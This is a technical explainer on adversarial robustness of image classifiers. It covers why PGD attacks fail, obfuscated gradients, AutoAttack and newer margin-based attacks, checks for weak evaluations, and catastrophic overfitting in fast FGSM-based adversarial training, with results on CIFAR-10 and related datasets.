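PGD usually keeps the same step size throughout, and it can fail if that size is too large or too small. In the one-input example from the previous section, with a margin of 0.2 − 2δ + 2.5δ² and a budget of 1, every δ between about 0.12 and 0.68 is an adversarial example. With a step of 1, the attack moves from 0 to 1, where the slope sends it back to 0, and the cycle repeats. The margin is positive at both points, so the attack fails however many steps it takes. With a step of 0.001, the attack reaches only 0.1 after 100 iterations, which is still short of the adversarial range.

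Croce and Hein found a similar problem on real networks in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, the paper that introduced AutoAttack. They ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using seven fixed step sizes. With every step size, the loss tended to level off below the best value they could reach by other means. The number of iterations is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength.

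The loss function can also make PGD fail. With cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, the computed gradient can round to zero when the network is very confident. Multiplying all the logits by 100 has this effect without changing any prediction, so a network can appear robust only because its logits are large. Carlini and Wagner avoided this problem by using logits in the loss.

In a CIFAR-10 network published by Atzmon and colleagues in 2019, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Croce and Hein showed that dividing the logits by a constant did not change the network's decisions but let PGD find many more adversarial examples. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, attacked the same network with 100 steps of PGD. Its clean accuracy was 81.30%, and its robust accuracy was 79.12%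 when the attack used cross-entropy loss and 40.07% when it used Carlini and Wagner's margin loss.

The third cause of failure is gradient masking, in which a network's gradients do not lead attacks to the adversarial examples that still exist nearby. A vanishing gradient is one form of it. Defenders can cause masking on purpose or by accident, and for several years it was the main reason that published defences looked better than they were.

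### The defences of 2018

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. They described three kinds and developed an attack technique to overcome each.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence includes an operation with no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every input value to the nearest tenth before passing it to the four-input linear classifier from the first section. A very small change to an input has no effect after rounding, so the slope is zero and PGD does not move. The attacker can keep the rounding when computing the output but ignore it when computing the gradient, because rounding changes the input so little. The gradient then has the signs of the classifier's weights, and one step of 0.1 produces the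 same adversarial example as before, with a score of −0.2. Athalye and colleagues named this technique Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). In general, it replaces the operation that has no useful derivative with a smooth approximation, but only on the backward pass. Using the approximation on the forward pass too made the attack much weaker or useless against the defences they tried.

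Stochastic gradients come from defences that use randomness, for example by randomly resizing each image. A gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. This method is called Expectation over Transformation.

Exploding and vanishing gradients often arise when a defence runs an optimisation loop on the input before classifying it, because the loop behaves like an extremely deep network. The attacker can avoid differentiating through the loop by searching only among inputs that the loop leaves unchanged.

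Athalye and colleagues applied these techniques to all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the budgets that the original papers had set. Accuracy under attack was 0% for four of the six, 5% for another and 9% for the last. The seventh, a defence for MNIST, kept 55%. These figures are for each defence alone, although some of the papers had proposed combining their defence with adversarial training.

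The two remaining defences were forms of adversarial training. The PGD-based method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, close to the figure in its own paper. A variant that trained partly on examples from another network kept 15% at ε = 0.015. A defence that does not mask its gradient can therefore still have low robustness, but an ordinary attack gives a more reliable estimate of it.

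### The four parts of AutoAttack

The 2018 attacks required experts to study each defence. Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run without tuning, because even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines had evaluated their defences badly. Their test, AutoAttack, combines two versions of an improved PGD with two older attacks and uses the same settings for every network.

#### Auto-PGD

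Auto-PGD chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed range for a pixel, and decides at fixed checkpoints whether to halve them. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
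2. The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving its step size, Auto-PGD returns to the point with the highest loss so far. Large early steps explore the allowed region, and smaller ones then search near the best point. Auto-PGD also adds momentum by keeping a quarter of the previous movement in each update.

In the one-input example, ignoring momentum, the attack moves back and forth between 1 and −1 when its steps are 2. Only half of these steps raise the loss, so the attack returns to 0 and tries steps of 1, which also go back and forth. It then halves the step again and moves from 0 to 0.5, where it succeeds because the margin is −0.175.

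Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 defended networks. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. Most of the exceptions were networks with masked gradients, where very large fixed steps worked best. The average gain was small, with Auto-PGD leaving a robust accuracy of 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the most reliable fixed-step version. Switching Auto-PGD to the loss described next helped more, lowering the average to 48.53%.

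#### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

With z for the logits, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ for the largest and third-largest of them, the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss is

DLR(x, y) = − (z_y − highest zᵢ among the labels i ≠ y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

The numerator is the margin. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the network classifies the input correctly, and it becomes positive when another class's logit exceeds the true class's. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the ratio stays the same. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves the ratio unchanged, because the numerator and denominator contain only differences between logits.

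For example, if the logits are 8, 6 and 2 and the first class is correct, the DLR loss is −2/6, or about −0.33. Multiplying the logits by ten gives −20/60, the same value. But the probability of the second class falls from 12% to about two in a billion, which makes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss far smaller.

The margin loss of Carlini and Wagner avoids exponentials but still depends on the scale of the logits. In Croce and Hein's tests, it was up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR on a network and never more than 5 points better. DLR helps mostly by avoiding such bad cases. Yu and colleagues attacked 15 CIFAR-10 networks with an L∞ budget of 8/255, and plain DLR was weaker than the Carlini–Wagner loss on all of them, slightly on 14 and clearly on one.

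AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR, running Auto-PGD once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted form beat the untargeted form in 35 of 36 comparisons, and on one network it reduced robust accuracy from 48% to 36%.

#### FAB and Square

FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, searches for the smallest change to an input that produces a wrong label, using repeated linear approximations as DeepFool does. The version in AutoAttack considers one wrong class at a time, because handling all of them together takes too much computation on datasets with many classes. It uses the gradients of the logits, so it can work on networks where the cross-entropy gradient has vanished.

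Square needs only the network's output scores. It changes the colours of a randomly placed square patch and keeps the change only if it lowers the true class's score margin over the other classes. AutoAttack allows up to 5,000 queries per image for this search. Square never computes a gradient, so wrong or missing gradients don't affect it, but its random search usually needs far more attempts than a working gradient attack.

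AutoAttack uses up to 1,900 iterations of its gradient-based attacks and 5,000 Square queries per image. In *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022) estimate that it takes about 100 times as much computation as PGD with 20 steps.

### What AutoAttack found in published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the paper had reported. For the exception, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and its creators had evaluated it with 180 restarts of a 200-step PGD. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. Across the 46 networks in the paper's main results, the median drop was about 3.9 points. The largest drop was on an MNIST network, from a reported 64.25% to zero.

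AutoAttack gave lower figures for randomised defences in all nine tests, by more than 10 points in seven of them. The largest drop was from 47.6% to 9.9%.

Four of the CIFAR-10 defences show why the ensemble needs different kinds of attack. All had a budget of about 8/255, and the figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Creators of the defence | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Reported in the original paper |
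|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |

The three gradient-based attacks agree to within half a point on the network by Mądry and colleagues. Cross-entropy leaves accuracy near 90% on the network by Pang and colleagues, while DLR breaks every image. FAB breaks no images on the network by Xiao and colleagues, where Square's random search does best. Across all 49 networks, the targeted DLR attack was the most reliable component. It was always within 12 points of the best of the four, whereas FAB fell as far as 59 points behind, Square 70 and cross-entropy 89.

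AutoAttack is still the standard test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust image classifiers, uses it. PGD alone continues to give higher robust accuracy than AutoAttack. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one CIFAR-10 network had 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

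AutoAttack is less useful for ranking networks that were not trained to be robust. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, found that AutoAttack reduced nearly all such networks to below 10% accuracy, and therefore used a mixture of FGSM and PGD to tell them apart. This mixture shows only how the networks differ in resistance to weaker attacks.

### Building the attack around the margin

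A higher cross-entropy loss doesn't always bring an input closer to misclassification. Suppose one allowed change to an input gives the true class a probability of 0.40 and two other classes 0.30 each, while another gives the true class 0.45 and the others 0.50 and 0.05. The first change has the higher loss (0.92 against 0.80), but only the second causes a misclassification. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy would return the first and miss the adversarial example.

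BETA, short for "best targeted attack", avoids this mismatch. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, presents it as part of an argument that attacker and defender should optimise different quantities. The network is wrong exactly when some other class j has a higher logit than the true class y, so the attacker's problem becomes

max over j ≠ y of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ( zⱼ(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ) ) ]

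BETA solves the inner problem separately for each wrong class by taking gradient steps on the logit difference, and keeps the result with the largest difference. A positive difference means the attack has succeeded. In the example, the first change gives negative differences for both wrong classes. The second gives a positive difference for the class with probability 0.50, so BETA keeps that change.

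An attack with an untargeted margin loss moves toward whichever incorrect class is currently closest, and it can miss an adversarial example that targeting another class would find. Targeting each incorrect class in turn avoids this, and the results for targeted DLR suggest that the gain can be large.

The claim that BETA is faster than AutoAttack rests on how few steps it takes. Robey's comparison on CIFAR-10 gave BETA 30 iterations and one restart, and gave AutoAttack four attacks with 100 iterations and five restarts. With nine wrong classes, BETA needs 270 gradient steps per image, about a seventh of the 1,900 gradient-based iterations in Croce and Hein's version of AutoAttack, and it makes no Square queries. The actual time saved also depends on how many images each program can skip after breaking them. On ImageNet, trying all 999 wrong classes would take about 30,000 steps, so BETA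 would lose its advantage unless it tried only the most likely classes. Gao and colleagues' margin-based attack ranks the target classes, so the computation it needs doesn't depend on the number of classes.

BETA also lacks AutoAttack's variety of attacks. It relies on gradients throughout, so a defence that makes the logits' gradients useless will defeat it, whereas Square might still succeed.

### Newer attacks with fewer steps

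The 2025 attack by Yu and colleagues keeps the cross-entropy loss and corrects the rounding problem by multiplying the logits by t/Δ at every step. Here Δ is the lead of the highest logit over the second-highest, and the attack treats t/Δ as a constant when computing the gradient. After this rescaling, the lead equals t, however large it was before. The value of t that minimizes the effect of rounding errors depends on the logits. With two classes it is about 1.28, which gives the wrong class a probability of about 22%. Without rescaling, a lead of 40 would give that class a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

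This attack came close to AutoAttack's strength with 100 iterations, while Yu and colleagues counted at least 4,900 iterations for AutoAttack. On the most robust of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks with an L∞ budget, robust accuracy was 65.95% under the new attack and 65.87% under AutoAttack. The difference was below 0.4 points on 14 of the 15 networks. On the other, which had been trained to increase its margins, robust accuracy was 47.05% under the new attack and 39.76% under AutoAttack. On five MNIST networks, robust accuracy was 0.2 to 3.7 points higher under the new attack than under AutoAttack, which fits Croce and Hein's finding that Square was AutoAttack's strongest component on all nine of their MNIST networks.

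The new attack did not exceed AutoAttack's success rate on any network, although it tied on one. Its advantage is that it uses about one forty-ninth as many iterations. Someone comparing many similar networks could reasonably accept an error of a few tenths of a point, but only running other attacks would have revealed the 7-point miss.

An attack that needs less compute also makes it possible to test more images. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) bases its attack on a margin between probabilities instead of logits, and runs it on a million images collected from the web. A stronger attack can't correct for a test set that represents the intended use badly, and the robustness of adversarially trained ImageNet networks differed significantly between this collection and the usual small test set.

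### Signs of a weak evaluation

Some results are impossible if an attack is doing its job. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of masked gradients, which lead to these checks:

- **One step against many.** A white-box attack with many steps should do at least as well as FGSM. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
- **Black-box against white-box.** A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can. If Square or transferred examples succeed more often than PGD, the gradients are misleading.
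- **Unlimited budget.** Every classifier should fail completely when the attacker can change the image without limit. On pixel values from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 0.5 is already enough to turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can keep more than 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes.
- **Larger budget.** Raising ε should raise the success rate, because every smaller change is still available.
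- **Random sampling.** Trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget should not reveal adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack found none.

A related check is to increase the number of steps. If the attacker keeps the best example found, more steps can't raise robust accuracy, and a large drop in accuracy shows that the shorter attack stopped too early. On the network by Xiao and colleagues, gradient-based attacks fail the black-box check, since the best of them left 32.34% accuracy and Square left 20.44%. FGSM fails the larger-budget check on Inception v3, where Dong and colleagues saw its success rate fall at the largest budgets.

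These checks can expose a bad evaluation, but a bad evaluation can also pass them. On the one-input example, PGD with a step of 1 gives the same result after 10 steps and after 1,000, because it keeps returning to the same points. When more steps don't change the result, the attack may have converged or may be stuck, and the attacker has to vary the step size, starting point and loss to find out which.

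The choice of attack can change how much a defence appears to help. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, June 2026) added a small module to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, keeping it differentiable to avoid obfuscated gradients. The network's robust accuracy was 58.66% under 20 steps of PGD and 57.01% under 100, so the attack appeared to have nearly converged. Under AutoAttack, however, accuracy was 47.28%. Without the module, the same network had 49.12% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD and 44.28% under AutoAttack. The module therefore added 9.5 percentage points under 20-step PGD but 3.0 under AutoAttack. It still seems to help, but most of the apparent gain came from images that AutoAttack could break and PGD did not.

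### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence, using knowledge of how that defence works. The attacker first identifies what the defence does to the input, the gradients or the decision rule. The attacker then replaces any operation that blocks the gradient, averages over any randomness and chooses a loss that reflects every condition the adversarial example must meet. If the defence includes a detector, for instance, the adversarial example has to fool both the classifier and the detector.

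*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that obfuscated gradients are unlikely to inflate AutoAttack results, because Square doesn't use gradients. This is reasonable for an ordinary adversarially trained network, where the different attacks usually give similar results. The argument is weaker when a defence blocks all three of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks, because the result then depends on Square alone. On the network by Pang and colleagues, Square alone would have given a robust accuracy of 35.82%, when the true figure was zero.

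AutoAttack also needs changes before it can test some defences properly. For randomised networks, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step and left out FAB, whose examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can stop them from fooling the network. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. According to Yu and colleagues, research from 2022 found that such evaluations still substantially overestimated the robustness of defences that combine several networks.

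Defenders can also keep adjusting a design until it passes any fixed public test, and may end up with one that resists those four attacks but not a fifth. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does.

For the same reason, a defence's settings must be fixed before it is attacked. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, re-examined AmI, a 2018 detector that compares a face-recognition network's output before and after some of its neurons are strengthened. At the default settings, AmI detected 66% of FGSM examples, compared with a published 91%. They could reproduce the published rates only by choosing a different value of one parameter for each attack, which a defender can't do in use without knowing which attack is coming. A further change allowed AmI to detect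 three Carlini–Wagner examples that it had missed, but it then also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 inputs that the network still classified correctly, about 92%.

The defence in Wang's *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) requires an attack designed for it. It assigns each image to the nearest of several class averages. It computes some of these averages from the current batch, grouping the images by the labels that the network's original classifier gives them. A tiny change to an image can switch its label and change the averages abruptly, so the gradient at one step is a poor guide to the next. Wang warns that standard gradient-based attacks would therefore make the defence look safer than it is.

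Wang therefore ran Auto-PGD on two substitutes for the defended network. One was the original classifier, whose labels determine the batch averages, and the other used smooth probabilities in place of hard labels. Wang also ran Square on the defended network itself and reported the lowest accuracy from any attack. Attacks on the original classifier showed that an early version of the defence, which used only averages from the current batch, had no real robustness. After Wang added stable averages from the whole training set, the defence improved the robust accuracy of one leading CIFAR-10 network from 74.1% to 76.4%.

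The gain of 2.3 points is more credible than a result from AutoAttack alone would have been, but the same person designed the defence and the attack. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences whose designers had all also argued that they were robust to adaptive white-box attacks. Most of those claims failed when other people tested them.

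## What happens when a network trained on FGSM examples meets a stronger attack?

A network trained on FGSM examples usually fails almost completely against a stronger attack. Lin trained a small residual network on plain FGSM examples of CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255. It classified 84.16% of clean test images correctly, but got every image wrong under 50-step PGD with ten restarts. The same design trained on ten-step PGD examples classified 80.55% of clean images correctly and 50.67% under the same attack. Testing with FGSM doesn't reveal this failure. *Robust Overfitting Does Matter* (Tang and Zhang, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which FGSM-trained networks classified up to 80% of FGSM examples correctly but nearly all PGD examples incorrectly.

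Researchers have since found ways to prevent this failure while still training with one-step attacks. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the best of these methods come within half a percentage point of PGD training. The evidence for larger budgets is older and less favourable.

### Early warnings

In 2016, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio trained ImageNet networks on single-step examples and found that the networks could score higher on FGSM examples than on clean images, an effect they called label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its step, so the pattern it adds to an image can carry information about that label. A network trained on many such patterns can learn to recognise them, which helps it classify the attacked images.

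Mądry and colleagues reported that FGSM-trained networks were not robust to projected gradient descent (PGD). *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) attributes this to FGSM's single step being too crude to find the points where the network is weakest. PGD training became the standard method, but each weight update needs several extra gradient computations. Fast adversarial training refers to methods that try to get similar robustness with one-step attacks or by reusing gradients.

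### How a single step can land somewhere harmless

Training on FGSM examples can favor a vulnerable network, as the one-input example from the section on multi-step attacks shows. FGSM uses the whole budget and moves to δ = 1, where the margin is 0.7, so it skips the errors between about δ = 0.12 and δ = 0.68. A second network, with margin 0.2 − 0.1δ, classifies the input correctly everywhere within the budget, but its margin at δ = 1 is only 0.1. The training loss on FGSM examples depends only on the margin at δ = 1, so the vulnerable first network has the lower loss.

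The same curve can also produce label leaking. If the clean margin is −0.1 instead of 0.2, the network misclassifies the clean input but classifies the FGSM example correctly, with a margin of 0.4.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a real network that had trained on FGSM examples at 8/255 and lost its robustness. Its accuracy stayed high with an FGSM step of 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. These steps are three quarters and one quarter of the budget, and the one-input example gives the same results at those fractions. Teymourian and colleagues call this "epsilon overfitting", because the network resists changes of particular sizes rather than all sizes up to ε.

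Tramèr and colleagues described this kind of outcome as a degenerate solution to the training problem, since the network can reduce its loss by making the attack weak. Their answer was ensemble adversarial training, which works as follows:

1. Train several other networks and keep their weights fixed.
2. Build single-step adversarial examples against those networks.
3. Train the new network on a mixture of these examples, examples built against itself, and clean images.

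In ensemble adversarial training, the network being trained can't change the examples generated from other, fixed networks by distorting its own loss surface, so it has to classify them correctly some other way. But those examples are rarely the perturbations that most increase its loss, and the momentum attacks of Dong and colleagues still transferred to ensemble-trained networks.

### Catastrophic overfitting in one training run

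Catastrophic overfitting is the sudden loss of nearly all robustness to multi-step attacks during training on single-step examples. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) defines it as occurring when accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images drops by more than 30 percentage points in one epoch (one pass through the training data) and stays below 10% for the next three epochs, while accuracy under FGSM remains above 30%.

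Pan followed plain FGSM training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. For about 19 epochs, the run looked healthy, with accuracy under ten-step PGD reaching 45%. One epoch later, it was 0.5%. Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights more often. The collapse took about 75 batches, roughly a fifth of an epoch. The table compares two sets of weights 100 batches apart:

| Measure | Last healthy weights | 100 batches later |
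|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The cosine is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. By the end of this interval, the FGSM step used in training was unrelated to the direction in which PGD found errors. The network was in effect training on harmless images, which may explain why its clean accuracy rose.

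A test slightly stronger than FGSM would not have revealed the collapse. Accuracy under three-step PGD with steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, while accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed. This is an accidental case of gradient masking.

During the collapse, about 16% of the initially robust images lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median image. These images tended to have the smallest clean margins, and images lost robustness in a similar order in a second, independently trained network.

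Pan looked for an earlier warning, as did Teymourian and colleagues. Pan found that the cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200–300 batches before robustness dropped. However, the curves come from three runs and were smoothed, which can make a sudden fall look gradual.

Teymourian and colleagues instead compare the gradient used to build the adversarial example with the gradient at the finished example. In the one-input example, the two gradients are −2 and +3, so they point in opposite directions. Training already computes almost everything needed for this measure. In one run, the measure began to drop at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated.

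### Does the training loss cause the collapse?

Lin attributes the collapse to a feedback loop. Some training images have a lower loss after the FGSM step than before it, and Lin calls these "abnormal adversarial examples". A few exist while the network is still robust, but training on them distorts the loss surface further, which produces more of them. In a run with a perturbation size of 16/255 and random starting points, their number grew 19-fold in the ninth epoch and reached about 66 times its earlier level in the tenth. Robust accuracy fell from its peak to almost zero within 18 weight updates. Leaving these examples out of training delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

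Pan disputes that the collapsed network is a better solution to the training problem. Pan compares the current weights with their exponential moving average, which moves 0.05% of the way toward the current weights at each update and so reflects roughly the last five epochs. The average kept 44–46% accuracy under ten-step PGD while the current weights collapsed. Along a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights, the training loss changed by at most 7.5% and ended no lower than it started, but robust accuracy fell by 69–77% of its initial value. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely affects the training loss, so training doesn't correct the drift.

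These measurements are evidence against the idea that the network collapses because it has found a much lower loss, but they don't show that the drift is random. Pan also reports that, in plain FGSM training, the drift has a persistent bias that eventually shifts the average too. Something in the training must be causing that bias, and Lin's circle is a plausible candidate.

The distortion is greatest in the first layers. When Lin set the largest 10% of the weights in the first five layers of a collapsed network to zero, accuracy under FGSM fell by 22 percentage points, but accuracy under PGD recovered only to 2.65%. Those weights support the false robustness to FGSM, but removing them restores little real robustness.

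### Varying the step

Wong, Rice and Kolter found in 2020 that a random starting point could prevent the collapse. With the settings that Lin used, each training step works as follows:

1. Add a random offset between −ε and +ε to every pixel.
2. Compute the gradient at the offset image.
3. Move every pixel by 1.25ε in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Clip the total change to the range from −ε to +ε.
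5. Update the weights on the resulting image.

In the one-input example, FGSM always ends at δ = 1, outside the adversarial range. With a random start, it ends inside that range about 22% of the time. For example, a start at −0.8 leads to 0.45, where the margin is about −0.19. The training loss is high at such points, so the next update can reduce the vulnerability.

N-FGSM, which de Jorge and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds more noise before the step. It draws the offset from between −2ε and +2ε, takes a step of size ε and skips the clipping. A pixel can therefore end as far as 3ε from its clean value, outside the budget the network is supposed to withstand. In the one-input example, N-FGSM ends in the adversarial range about 28% of the time.

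Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed gradient alignment (GradAlign) in 2020 to make the loss surface more linear directly. At each training step, it computes the gradient at the clean image and at a random point nearby, then adds a penalty that grows as the cosine between the two gradients falls. When the gradients are nearly parallel, the loss surface is nearly linear, and FGSM works well on it. The penalty slows training because it requires differentiating through the gradients themselves. In Lin's timings, an epoch took 36.1 seconds with GradAlign, 11.0 with N-FGSM and 59.1 with ten-step PGD.

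Lin's remedy, abnormal adversarial examples regularisation (AAER), penalises the examples behind the vicious circle. It computes the loss before and after the FGSM step and marks an image as abnormal if the loss fell. The penalty is the share of abnormal images in the batch multiplied by a measure of how abnormal they are. That measure combines their average fall in loss with the amount by which their logits change more than those of normal images. AAER adds almost no training time, and an epoch takes 11.2 seconds.

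### The collapse depends on the budget

A method can look safe at one budget and collapse at the next. Lin trained the same network design for 30 epochs at four budgets and tested the final weights with AutoAttack at the budget used in training. The results on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs, were:

| Training method | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 43.17% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
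| Free adversarial training | 40.23% | 28.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| GradAlign | 44.82% | 30.05% | 19.60% | 7.89% |
| N-FGSM | 44.43% | 30.32% | 19.06% | 6.78% |
| N-FGSM with AAER | 44.79% | 30.76% | 20.18% | 8.46% |
| Two-step PGD | 42.97% | 28.63% | 18.52% | 3.77% |
| Ten-step PGD (20 steps at 32/255) | 46.95% | 33.30% | 22.29% | 11.48% |

Free adversarial training repeats each batch several times, each time using one backward pass to update both the weights and the changes to the images. It still works at a perturbation size of 12/255, where the random start fails, but collapses at 16/255.

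A longer step leaves more room for the loss surface to bend between the clean image and the FGSM example. This fits the order in which the methods fail, but network size also matters. On the larger WideResNet-34, training with a random start collapsed already at 8/255, with zero accuracy under PGD compared with 49.72% for N-FGSM. A remedy that works on a small network may therefore fail on a larger one against the same attack.

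At a budget of 32/255, even networks that avoid collapse have little practical value. A classifier that gives every image the same label would keep 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under any attack, because its output never changes. None of the fast methods reached 10%, and multi-step PGD only just exceeded it.

AAER has the highest robust accuracy among the fast methods at 12, 16 and 32/255, and nearly matches GradAlign at 8/255. Most of this accuracy comes from N-FGSM, to which AAER adds 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points. At 16/255, AAER's gain of 1.1 points is smaller than the standard deviation between N-FGSM runs, which is 1.8 points. Lin also chose the strength of the penalty separately for each budget and dataset. The strongest evidence for AAER is on CIFAR-100 at 32/255, where N-FGSM's robust accuracy fell to zero and AAER's was 3.46%.

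A later comparison, *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), casts more doubt on AAER's small gain. It trained more than 20 methods with the same network designs, training schedule and data. On CIFAR-10, N-FGSM scored 47.38% under AutoAttack with AAER and 47.77% without it. On Tiny ImageNet, its score fell from 18.79% without AAER to 8.74% with it, with large differences between runs. The benchmark trained for 100 epochs, compared with 30 in Lin's experiments.

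### Remedies from 2025 and 2026

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, adjusts the length of the step to the curvature of the loss. Suppose the slope along the step halves after a distance of 0.2. If the loss is quadratic, the slope reaches zero after 0.4, so that is the best place to stop. In the one-input example, this calculation finds the lowest margin exactly. SORA uses

α* = min( α_max, α₀ / (1 − v) )

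where v is a running average of the slope after the step divided by the slope before it, α₀ is 0.02 and α_max is 2ε. If v is 0.5, the step is 0.04, or about 10/255. If the loss is nearly straight, v is close to 1 and the step reaches its maximum. SORA then draws a separate step size for each pixel value between zero and α*. To save time, it estimates v from previous batches, on the assumption that the weights change little from one to the next.

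On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step size almost throughout training, so adjusting it made little difference. The adjustment mattered more on PathMNIST, a set of small medical images. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, SORA's accuracy was 35.54%, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM and 1.89% for AAER. When Teymourian and colleagues removed the step-size calculation, SORA's accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped from 45.56% to 17.23%.

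The competing methods ran with the best settings from their original papers, which were not chosen for PathMNIST. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings but found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and CIFAR-10. A long search for settings can use up the time that the faster attack saves in training.

Another group of methods penalises the change in the logits between a clean image and its adversarial version. You and Lee derive such a penalty from an upper bound on the adversarial loss. With z for the clean logits, z′ for the adversarial ones and g for the gradient of the clean loss with respect to the logits, they minimise

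L(z) + (z′ − z) · g + ¼‖z′ − z‖²

The last term penalises any large change in the logits, including one that makes the right answer more confident. It therefore discourages the curve in the one-input example, where FGSM raises the margin from 0.2 to 0.7. But the bound applies only to the change that the training attack found, so a small value of this loss doesn't rule out a harmful change elsewhere within the budget that one FGSM step misses.

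Pan combines two logit penalties with a reset. After every epoch, the method measures accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 held-out images. If accuracy is more than 8 points below its best value, the method replaces the current weights with their moving average and continues training. The threshold has to fit in a narrow gap, because accuracy never fell by more than 6.5 points in healthy runs and fell by at least 9.6 in the first bad epoch of every collapse. In one run, a threshold of 8 led to a final accuracy of 50.61% under AutoAttack. A threshold of 10 triggered the reset one epoch later, when the moving average was already damaged, and the final accuracy was 7.94%.

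Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets and none of four collapsed with them, although the method triggered a reset in only one of those four. Pan acknowledges that four successes are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. In another run, accuracy on the held-out images stayed high while robustness on the test set vanished, so the method can't catch every failure. Resets also can't fix plain FGSM training, because the average eventually collapses there too.

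### Does cheap training now match multi-step training?

It very nearly does at 8/255 on small image networks. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack from Pan and Yao's benchmark and adds Pan's later method. NuAT penalises the change in logits between clean and adversarial examples across a whole batch, and LIET, from 2025, removes label information during training.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Training time on CIFAR-10 |
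|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 7,027 s |
| Pan's logit penalties with resets | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% | about 3,800 s |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 2,937 s |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 2,605 s |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 5,612 s |
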